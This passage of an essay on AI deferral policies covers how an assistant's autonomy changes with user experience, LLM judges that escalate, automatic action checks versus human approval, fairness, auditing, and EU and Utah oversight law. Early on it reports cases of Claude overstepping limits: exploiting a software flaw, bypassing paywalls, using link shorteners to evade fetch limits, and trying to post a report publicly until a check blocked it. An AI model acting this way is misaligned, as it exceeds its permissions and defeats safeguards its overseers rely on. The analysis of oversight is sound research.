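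Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. In the military terms from earlier, users moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". This makes the agent's own judgment more important, because a user who no longer approves each step may notice a wrong assumption only after the agent has built on it.

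An agent can also meet an obstacle that has nothing to do with unclear instructions, such as a website that demands a fee. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action that Claude should not have taken:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
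- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact. The workarounds are the most instructive cases for deferral. In HiL-Bench, an agent fails because it doesn't notice that it lacks information, but an agent that looks for a way around a paywall or a limit has already seen a sign that it should stop. A person should have decided whether to go further, and asking would have taken little effort. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, a remedy that does not depend on Claude learning to ask.

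Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A separate automatic check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. The escalation came from this check, not from Claude, much as a deferral policy can be separate from the classifier it supervises.

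### Models that grade other models

Developers need enormous numbers of judgments about which of two answers is better, both to train language models and to evaluate them, and they often use another language model as the judge. A judge that is unsure could pass the pair to a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to decide which verdicts to trust. It works in three steps:

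1. The judge rates the pair five times. Each time, its prompt includes a few sample ratings that stand for a different human rater. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning answer, so it is low when the simulated raters disagree.
2. The developer collects human ratings for about 500 pairs and sets a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human raters. Starting from a very high confidence threshold, the developer lowers it for as long as a statistical upper limit on the disagreement stays within the target.
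3. If a pair falls below the threshold, a stronger and more expensive judge rates it. If the strongest judge is also unsure, the system gives no verdict.

The method guarantees at least a 90% chance that the system will meet the target on the pairs it rates. The guarantee holds only if the 500 pairs resemble the new ones. In a test where the new answers came from models absent from the 500 pairs, the method still met its targets over 90% of the time.

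Jung and colleagues compared their method with trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence was at least as high as the target. Each figure comes from 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Task and target | Method | Pairs rated | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4's own confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Summaries, 90% | Jung and colleagues | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4's own confidence | 95.2% | 0.1% |
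| Chatbot answers, 85% | Jung and colleagues | 63.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 was too confident for the simple rule to work. The reliable method offers a guarantee but covers fewer cases. Jung and colleagues imagine a developer with a million pairs to rate. At the coverage they achieved on summaries, 443,000 would be left unrated, and a person spending one minute on each would need about 7,400 hours. The models in these tests are old, and a better judge should leave fewer pairs, but someone would still have to decide what to do with them.

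Jung and colleagues did not defer the remaining pairs of chatbot answers to people, but they did measure how much people agree about them. They collected three to five human ratings for every pair. On average, 90.2% of raters sided with the majority on pairs the system had rated, compared with 81.5% on pairs it had left out.

The lower figure overstates agreement, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. If raters tossed coins, each would side with the majority 75% of the time on average in a group of three, and 69% in a group of five. So on the pairs the system left out, people agreed only somewhat more often than chance. These pairs are ambiguous, and one more opinion does little to settle them. A developer might do better to ask several people about fewer pairs, or to leave the most disputed ones out of the training data.

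### When the person judges worse than the model

In this kind of grading, the human majority is right by definition, just as a viewer is right about which of two films they preferred. But whether a command will destroy a database doesn't depend on anyone's preference, and a person can be a worse judge of that than the model.

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve individual actions. Anthropic's article on auto mode reports that users approved 97% of these requests. This high rate does not by itself prove that users were careless, since most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

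To see whether people noticed danger, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier that reviews each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

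Habit explains only part of the testers' failure to catch dangerous commands. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so even at the start they missed about five out of six. Automation bias may also have contributed, and so may the prevalence effect, since dangerous commands are rare.

The test probably makes people look worse than they are at work, because the testers were not protecting their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a product that needs less supervision. The comparison leaves out false alarms, so it does not show how much harmless work the check blocks. Still, the difference is too large for these objections to reverse easily.

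The counts also allow comparisons between different ways of dividing the decision. People blocked only six commands that the check allowed, so people and the check blocked the same 137 commands. The table is based on the assumption that people would respond as they did in the study.

| Who can stop a command | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| The automatic check alone | 937 (89.0%) |
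| Either of them | 943 (89.6%) |
| The person, but only for commands the check flags | 137 (13.0%) |

The last row shows deferral in the strict sense, which would lose nearly all of the protection. A warning from the check would probably make people more careful than the testers were, but they would have to become several times better to match the check. Giving both a veto is safest, but it stops only six more commands in 1,053 and requires a person to review every request. Under the optimal rule, a person this much worse than the model should not decide these cases even if consultations are free.

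Anthropic made the automatic check the default for many users in August 2026. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, so people take over when their approval could do the most harm. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. For these, users must leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves.

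Data from real use also favor the automatic check, though the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software, accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

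Asking people can still be useful despite these results. A user is the best authority on which pit stops count as quick, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay attention when asked what they want. But they are bad at catching rare dangers in a long series of routine requests. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be sound if reviewers see such changes rarely and have enough time to read them, but the experiment with the 1,053 testers did not cover that situation.

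## Which errors never reach the human, and who bears them?

If a model is highly confident but wrong about a case, a policy that defers only low-confidence cases won't send it to an expert. Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases, decides 90% of them itself and gets 2% of those wrong. No expert sees those 180 errors. If the experts get 10% of the 1,000 deferred cases wrong, they make 100 errors, so most of the mistakes are in the cases where the model was most confident.

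Deferring more cases catches some of these errors, but the number of extra deferrals needed to catch each one rises. By Chow's calculation, an operator whose threshold is already at 98% has to defer about fifty more cases to avoid one error, assuming the confidence scores are accurate. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines questions that two language models answered with at least 95% confidence. Dropping the least certain fifth of the answers raised accuracy on the rest by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points. Checking whether a model gave consistent answers was no better than chance at finding the errors, because the models kept repeating the same made-up answers.

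### When the incoming cases change

A classifier's confidence roughly reflects how far a case lies from the boundary between two categories. An unfamiliar case can lie far from the boundary on the wrong side, so the classifier can be confident and wrong about it even if it was well calibrated on past cases.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial photographs, adding simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise. On clean images, having each model abstain on the 10% of cases where it was least confident raised accuracy on the rest. As the images got worse, the gain shrank to zero, and for a few models it turned negative. Under the heaviest cloud, the models were right on only about 15% of images, but their confidence scores stayed so high that they abstained on almost none.

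The usual fixes for overconfidence did little. Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence by a single factor, fitted here on clean images. For models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy under medium cloud was 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after. Another type of classifier roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images. The researchers damaged the images artificially and trained only the final layer of each classifier, so full retraining might give different results.

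Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested a whole deferral system at new locations. Their model uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. At its home station, the model was wrong on 7.3% of days, and Chow's rule deferred 31.0% of days. At ten other stations, the model was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days, but the rule deferred only 8.2% to 35.6%. Even if every deferred day at the worst station was an error, no reviewer would see the model's errors on at least 47% of days there.

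Yu and colleagues also tried a check that ignores confidence and treats days as risky when their readings differ from the training data. It sent every day at all ten stations to review. With a reviewer who is always right and has unlimited time, reviewing every day gave the lowest loss at eight stations. But when reviewers had to take a fixed share of days, the check selected them hardly any better than Chow's rule did. Such a check can warn an operator not to rely on the model in a new place, but it cannot pick out the wrong answers. It also misses changes that leave the readings looking normal but alter how they relate to water temperature.

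A learned deferral policy may be more fragile than a threshold on uncertainty. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned policies with five measures of uncertainty on photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. When noise was added to the photographs, one learned policy tended to defer images the classifier got right and keep those it got wrong, while two of the uncertainty measures still worked. On photographs from an unfamiliar camera, no classifier was accurate enough to make the comparison worthwhile. The losses used to train the learned policies did not account for whether an expert was right, so the test left out the main advantage of learning to defer.

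### How the errors fall across groups

Errors that the expert never sees can fall mostly on one group of people, and the experts may be biased too. Madras and colleagues tested whether learning to defer could make a system fairer as well as more accurate. They simulated all the experts with neural networks that had information the model lacked.

| | COMPAS | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether a defendant will reoffend | Whether a patient has illnesses that raise the risk of death |
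| Groups compared | Black and non-Black | Over and under 70 |
| Test cases | 3,309 | 20,044 |
| Decision-maker's extra information | Whether the defendant reoffended violently | The patient's main condition |
| Model's error rate | 29% | 21% |
| Accurate decision-maker's error rate | 24% | 16% |

The researchers measured unfairness as the average gap between the two groups in false-positive and false-negative rates. With the accurate decision-maker, learning to defer gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than a reject option. It kept this advantage with a second decision-maker trained to be strongly biased. The policy compensated for the bias by deferring at different rates for the two groups.

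The researchers reversed 30% of the decisions about younger defendants and about male patients to create an inconsistent decision-maker. This would lower a decision-maker's accuracy on such a group from, for example, 76% to about 60%. The inconsistent decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model, but the best learned policies were more accurate than either. They deferred more cases from the group that the decision-maker judged reliably and fewer from the other. The most accurate policies also had the highest accuracy on the worst-off of four subgroups, so the improvement did not come at that subgroup's expense.

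As in other tests with simulated experts, the set-up favoured the method. In the COMPAS data, the extra information revealed the answer for every violent reoffender. The system must also have each person's group membership when it decides, according to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026).

A policy that uses only the model's confidence can't adjust to groups in this way. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let models abstain on their least confident cases in five datasets where models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. In one, models had to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

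Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it helped the group with the lowest accuracy much less. On celebrity photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, a set of sentence pairs, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

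Confident errors are concentrated in the group where the model is least accurate. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, abstaining raises accuracy on a group if the model is right on more than half of its cases and lowers it if the model is right on less than half. To apply this to deferral, suppose each group has 100 cases and the expert is wrong on 10% of the deferred ones.

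| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the model decides everything | 10 | 60 |
| Cases deferred | 10 | 40 |
| Errors among the cases the model keeps | 5 of 90 | 40 of 60 |
| Expert's errors | 1 | 4 |
| Total errors with deferral | 6 | 44 |

On the cases the model keeps, its accuracy rises from 90% to 94% for the majority and falls from 40% to 33% for the minority, which is the pattern Jones and colleagues describe. Both groups still have fewer errors in total, and the gap between them narrows from 50 errors to 38, because the expert corrects many of the minority's deferred cases. Jones and colleagues measured only the cases the models kept, so their results don't prove that deferring to a good expert makes anyone worse off. But in this example, 40 of the 45 errors that no expert sees fall on the minority.

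Jones and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training the model to minimise its loss on whichever group it does worst on. Abstaining then improved accuracy in every group, although small gaps remained on two datasets. This method requires training data that records which group each case belongs to. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes later methods that balance abstentions across groups, but argues that researchers usually check only broad groups and can miss differences between smaller ones.

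Less evidence comes from recorded human answers. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) compared radiologists' recorded answers on deferred chest X-rays with the model's predictions for the same images. For male patients, deferral raised accuracy on these images by up to 26 percentage points. For female patients, the gain was smaller and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. They conclude that deferral benefited men but not women, which is stronger than the data allow because women may also have benefited.

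### Who waits for a human

Deferral can itself be a burden. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) discusses loan applicants from groups with little or poor credit data. A model is more often unsure about these applicants, so more of them go to manual review, where they wait longer and depend on the judgement of a particular loan officer. The officer may be no better than the model at predicting whether someone will repay years later.

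Deferral rates are sometimes similar across groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict students' learning abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for female students, male students and those who gave no gender. Rates varied more by school year, from 15% to 18% in years 5 to 8 to 22% to 29% in years 9 to 11, probably because older students get harder mathematics. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could deliberately make deferral uneven by using "uncertainty" as an excuse to defer people it would prefer not to serve.

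*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) points out that a group's error rate can look low simply because the model abstained on most of that group's cases. An evaluation therefore needs each group's coverage as well as its error rate.

### Why a live system is hard to evaluate

To find out whether deferral works, an operator would ideally compare the expert's and the model's decisions on the same cases, but live use usually reveals only one of the two. Comparing their error rates is misleading because the policy deliberately gives them different cases. An expert who is right on 85% of deferred cases may look worse than a model that is right on 98% of the cases it keeps, even if the model would have been right on only 60% of the expert's cases. The paired design of the Spanish screening trial avoided this problem, but using it permanently would save no work.

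Palomba and colleagues treat the decision to defer like a medical treatment and estimate its effect. When the operator can also run the model on the deferred cases and the right answers are known, the effect is the expert's accuracy on those cases minus the model's. The gain in overall accuracy is this effect multiplied by the share of cases deferred, so it can look small even when deferral helps a lot on those cases. When the model kept about 90% of the CIFAR-10H images, people were 26.5 points more accurate than the model on the rest, which adds only about 2.7 points to overall accuracy. On galaxy photographs, deferring more than 30% of the images made the system less accurate.

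In the second situation, the model's answers on deferred cases are unavailable, for instance because a company won't show them to an outside auditor. Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of the deferral threshold. These cases should be nearly alike, except that the model decides those on one side and the expert decides those on the other. Suppose the model is right on 88% of the cases it just barely keeps, and the expert is right on 93% of those the system just barely defers. The expert is then about five points better at the threshold, and the operator should defer more if that added accuracy is worth more than the price of a consultation.

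The method assumes that neither party's accuracy jumps at the threshold for some other reason, which nobody can verify directly. It also needs many cases near the threshold, and most of the estimates on real data were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Its main limitation is that it covers only borderline cases. The 180 confident errors in the opening example may be far from the threshold, where neither of these comparisons would find them.

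### Auditing a random sample

The most direct remedy is to send experts a random sample of the cases the model decided. If the model is wrong on a share p of those cases, the chance that n audits include at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the number of audits needed, assuming the experts recognise every error.

| Error rate | For a 95% chance of finding an error | For a 99% chance |
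|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a similar calculation for auditing AI research. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. In the opening example, 149 audits would add about 15% to the experts' workload of 1,000 cases. Measuring the error rate takes more work than finding one error, and the experts would need to check about 750 cases to estimate a 2% rate to within about one percentage point.

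Auditors need to sample small groups separately. Suppose a group accounts for 5% of the automated cases and the model is wrong on 10% of them. Auditing 29 cases from this group gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, but a sample drawn from all automated cases would need about 580 cases to include 29 from the group.

An operator can also use the table to estimate a limit on the error rate from past audits. If 149 audits find no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate was below 2% when the model decided those cases, but the rate may have risen since. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past audits cannot put any limit on the current error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change. To be 95% confident that the current rate is below 2%, the operator needs 199 clean audits if the rate may have risen by half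 a percentage point, and 299 if it may have risen by one point. If it may have risen by two points, no number of clean audits is enough.

Deng simulated such audits on recorded online payments. The simulation allowed at most 2% fraud among automatically approved payments, and each audit's result took three days to arrive. If the risk was stable, the system could decide 84% of payments automatically. Allowing for a possible rise in risk of 0.05 percentage points a day cut this to 5%.

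More auditing can reduce people's workload. When risk was stable, auditing 5% of payments left analysts with 27.0% of all payments to review, including the audits. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because the extra evidence justified automating more payments. At 30%, the audits themselves raised the workload to 37.6%.

Auditors also make mistakes, which matter most when the model's errors are rare. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of cases, and an expert catches 90% of these errors but wrongly rejects 3% of the model's right answers. The audit would show an error rate of 4.7%, and about three-fifths of the reported errors would be the expert's own. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that if nobody knows how reliable the auditors are, a single answer per case generally cannot establish the true rate. A second expert could review every disagreement, which in this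 example means about five extra readings per hundred audits. To estimate how many errors the first expert missed, the second would also have to check some cases where the first agreed with the model.

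## When does the law require a human, and who answers for the decision?

An operator can choose how many automated cases to audit, but for some decisions the law gives the people affected a right to have a human involved. For example, a bank in the EU might receive 10,000 loan applications a year. Its system decides 9,000 of them, including 2,000 refusals, and defers the other 1,000 to loan officers. One EU law protects each applicant against decisions that a machine makes alone, and another requires that people can supervise the system as a whole.

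### The right to a person

*Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the article applies to the bank's 2,000 automatic refusals. The test applies to each decision separately, so the bank can't answer a refused applicant by pointing out that loan officers decided 1,000 other applications.

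Lawyer Thomas Helbing's guide, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Our bank would probably rely on consent or the contract. The contract exception is less certain, because a bank that employs loan officers has to explain why they could not also decide the other 9,000 applications.

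If the bank relies on either of these exceptions, it must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision. This requirement is in the article's third paragraph, which Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* reproduces.

This creates a second route to a loan officer. Applicants can contest any refusal that seems wrong, however confident the model was, so the right to contest can catch some of the confident errors that deferral misses. If 5% of the refused applicants used it, the officers would get 100 cases a year on top of their 1,000. But it can catch only wrongful refusals, since nobody contests a loan that the bank should have refused, and some people who deserved a loan will give up rather than contest.

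### When the human only follows a score

The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, made it less certain that the deferred applications fall outside Article 22, even though a person decides them. The judgment was the court's first interpretation of the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A bank refused a loan to the applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore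 fall on the credit agency and not just on the lender.

Without this reading, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection. The lender could point to the employee who signed the refusal, and the agency could reply that it had decided nothing, even though only the agency knew how it had calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply inside our bank. Suppose the loan officers see the model's score on each of the 1,000 deferred applications and follow it on 995. That would be suspicious even if the model were good, because the system deferred the applications it was unsure about. If the model is right on 70% of them, an officer with excellent judgement should disagree with it on roughly 300. A court could well conclude that the score had decided nearly all of these cases, which would fit the EDPS's view of rubber-stamped outputs.

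Hiding the score from the officers would make their decisions clearly their own, and the experiments on automation bias support hiding it for a different reason. The UK's version of the regulation has a related test, under which a decision counts as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement. According to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, anyone assessing whether there is meaningful involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics.

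### Supervising the whole system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate to the risk, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

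None of this requires a person to approve every loan. The act requires something similar only for some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, where at least two people must separately confirm a match. In the military terms used earlier, Article 14 requires a human on the loop, so a system that decides 90% of applications by itself can comply.

Deferring the other 10% is not enough to comply, though, because the loan officers never see the 9,000 applications the model decides. The bank also needs someone who monitors those decisions, for instance by tracking refusal rates and auditing a sample, and has the power to reverse them or switch the system off.

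The bank has some time to arrange this. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the bank's, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to let companies have the technical standards before they must meet the requirements. Those standards are still being prepared. In December 2026, the bank already has to comply with Article 22 but not yet with Article 14.

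### Utah's rule that loosens by stages

The EU provisions do not change as a system builds up a record. Utah is trying a rule that does. In a one-year pilot that ends on 5 October 2027, an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

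1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. From then on, a physician checks a sample each week.

The state's own account, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move on only after hundreds of cases in which the physicians and the AI have agreed at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stop". Physicians then review prescriptions weekly after the fact, and later audit at least 10% of them each month. The binding requirements are in the safety protocol attached to the company's contract with the state, the office's *Agreement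 Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

Whether a rule loosens after 100 patients or after a measured result matters more than the number of physicians. A rule based only on a patient count can loosen even if the system has performed badly. And 100 patients is a small sample. Even if a physician found no mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

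The hard stops are fixed deferral rules. The AI must block or escalate any patient who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, whatever its confidence. Patients can also ask for a person at any time. The state writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours and go back to human review of every prescription.

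A 95% agreement rate between physicians and an AI is hard to interpret for two reasons. Physicians who see the AI's proposal before judging the case may agree too easily, and the right rate depends on how often physicians agree with each other. If two dermatologists agree on 93% of acne cases, an AI that matches them on 95% is doing well, but if they agree on 99%, the AI is making choices they would not. To address the second problem, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish their AI's disagreement rate alongside a measured rate between humans.

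No results from the Nolla pilot seem to have appeared by early December 2026, and the company's claim that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations predates the pilot. Utah has reported more about an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to the state's slides, clinicians agreed with this AI as often as with each other, and most disagreements involved only mild risks. Even so, *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) found in November that a practitioner was still authorising every request.

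The state has also made it harder for Doctronic to leave that first phase. Originally, 250 prescriptions of any kind were enough, but now each group of medications needs its own 250 before it can advance. Under the old rule, easy renewals of one common drug could have loosened the checks on drugs the AI had hardly handled.

In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot because, as Tanner reports, it believed that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed its letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that the pilot's stages make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

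A draft law that Utah's AI office published on 24 November 2026 is partly in line with the critics' view. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a blog post on the draft, describes how the draft defines meaningful review. A licensed clinician must evaluate each output for the individual patient before it reaches them, and must be able to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, does not count. By that definition, only the first stage of the Nolla pilot includes meaningful review. The draft would still allow the later stages, but only under a temporary agreement with the state like the one Nolla has now.

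### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, though the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. Because the requirement still reassures people, an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm that it would otherwise have had to defend. When something goes wrong, attention turns to the employee who was supposed to notice.

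The experiments with physicians and programmers support the first part of this argument. Article 14 seems open to this criticism, because someone can be well aware of automation bias and still accept a wrong answer.

The objection only partly applies to deferral. A loan officer who gets an application without the model's score judges it as usual, rather than looking for a rare mistake among mostly correct outputs. But deferral can also offer false comfort, because our bank could truthfully advertise a human in the loop even though the model alone decides nine out of ten applications.

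Green would keep oversight but require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then be able to review that justification before the system goes live. I think this puts the burden of proof in the right place. Parts of Utah's approach resemble this proposal.

Its draft law rules out review by a clinician who can't judge an output because they have too many to review, or too little time or information.

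However, Utah's thresholds mostly measure the AI, not the people who check it. An agreement rate of 95% does not show whether a physician would have stopped a dangerous prescription. To find out, a regulator could have the company slip 50 prescriptions with known mistakes into the physicians' queue, with safeguards to keep them from reaching patients. If the physicians stopped only ten, the regulator would know that the review catches about a fifth of such mistakes and could decide whether that is enough.

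### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how responsibility can fall on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. She named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in a "moral crumple zone" the person absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation is protected.

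One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to take over with confusing readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. A deferral system can put an expert in a similar position, with a hard case, little warning and full responsibility.

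Nonalgorithmic summarises two studies of malpractice cases that suggest an AI can increase the blame placed on a doctor. In one, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. Telling people that half of the AI's flags were false alarms lowered that figure to 48.8%. These were individual opinions, not verdicts, but they give a radiologist a legal reason to follow the AI even against the evidence.

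In the other study, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before the flag. Hospitals often decide whether radiologists do that first reading, so their procedures can change how much blame a radiologist gets.

The terms of the Nolla pilot show how a crumple zone can arise. Every prescription is issued under a supervising physician's licence, even in the later stages, when no physician sees a prescription until after it is issued. Other terms spread responsibility more fairly. The company may not disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service and must carry insurance or insure itself, and patients keep their right to sue for malpractice.

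The draft law would go further for systems that act before a clinician's review, treating anyone who controls one, including the developer, as a health care provider. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them. The law would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output met the standard of care, unless a reasonable clinician would have caught the error.

Deferral makes it easier to trace who is responsible, because each case has one decider and the system can record whether it was the model or the expert. If the model refuses a good applicant with 97% confidence, the record shows that no loan officer was involved and that the bank has to answer for the refusal. In an advisory system, an officer would have signed the same refusal, and it would be hard to tell afterwards how much the officer had contributed to it.

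The SCHUFA judgment suggests a limit to this argument, since the person named on a decision may not be the one who made it. A useful record would therefore include what the officer saw, how long the officer had, and why the system deferred the case. If an officer wrongly refuses a deferred application after 20 minutes with the full file, the mistake is the officer's. But if a surge in deferrals had left only 90 seconds for each file, the managers who set the threshold and the staffing would be more responsible than the officer.
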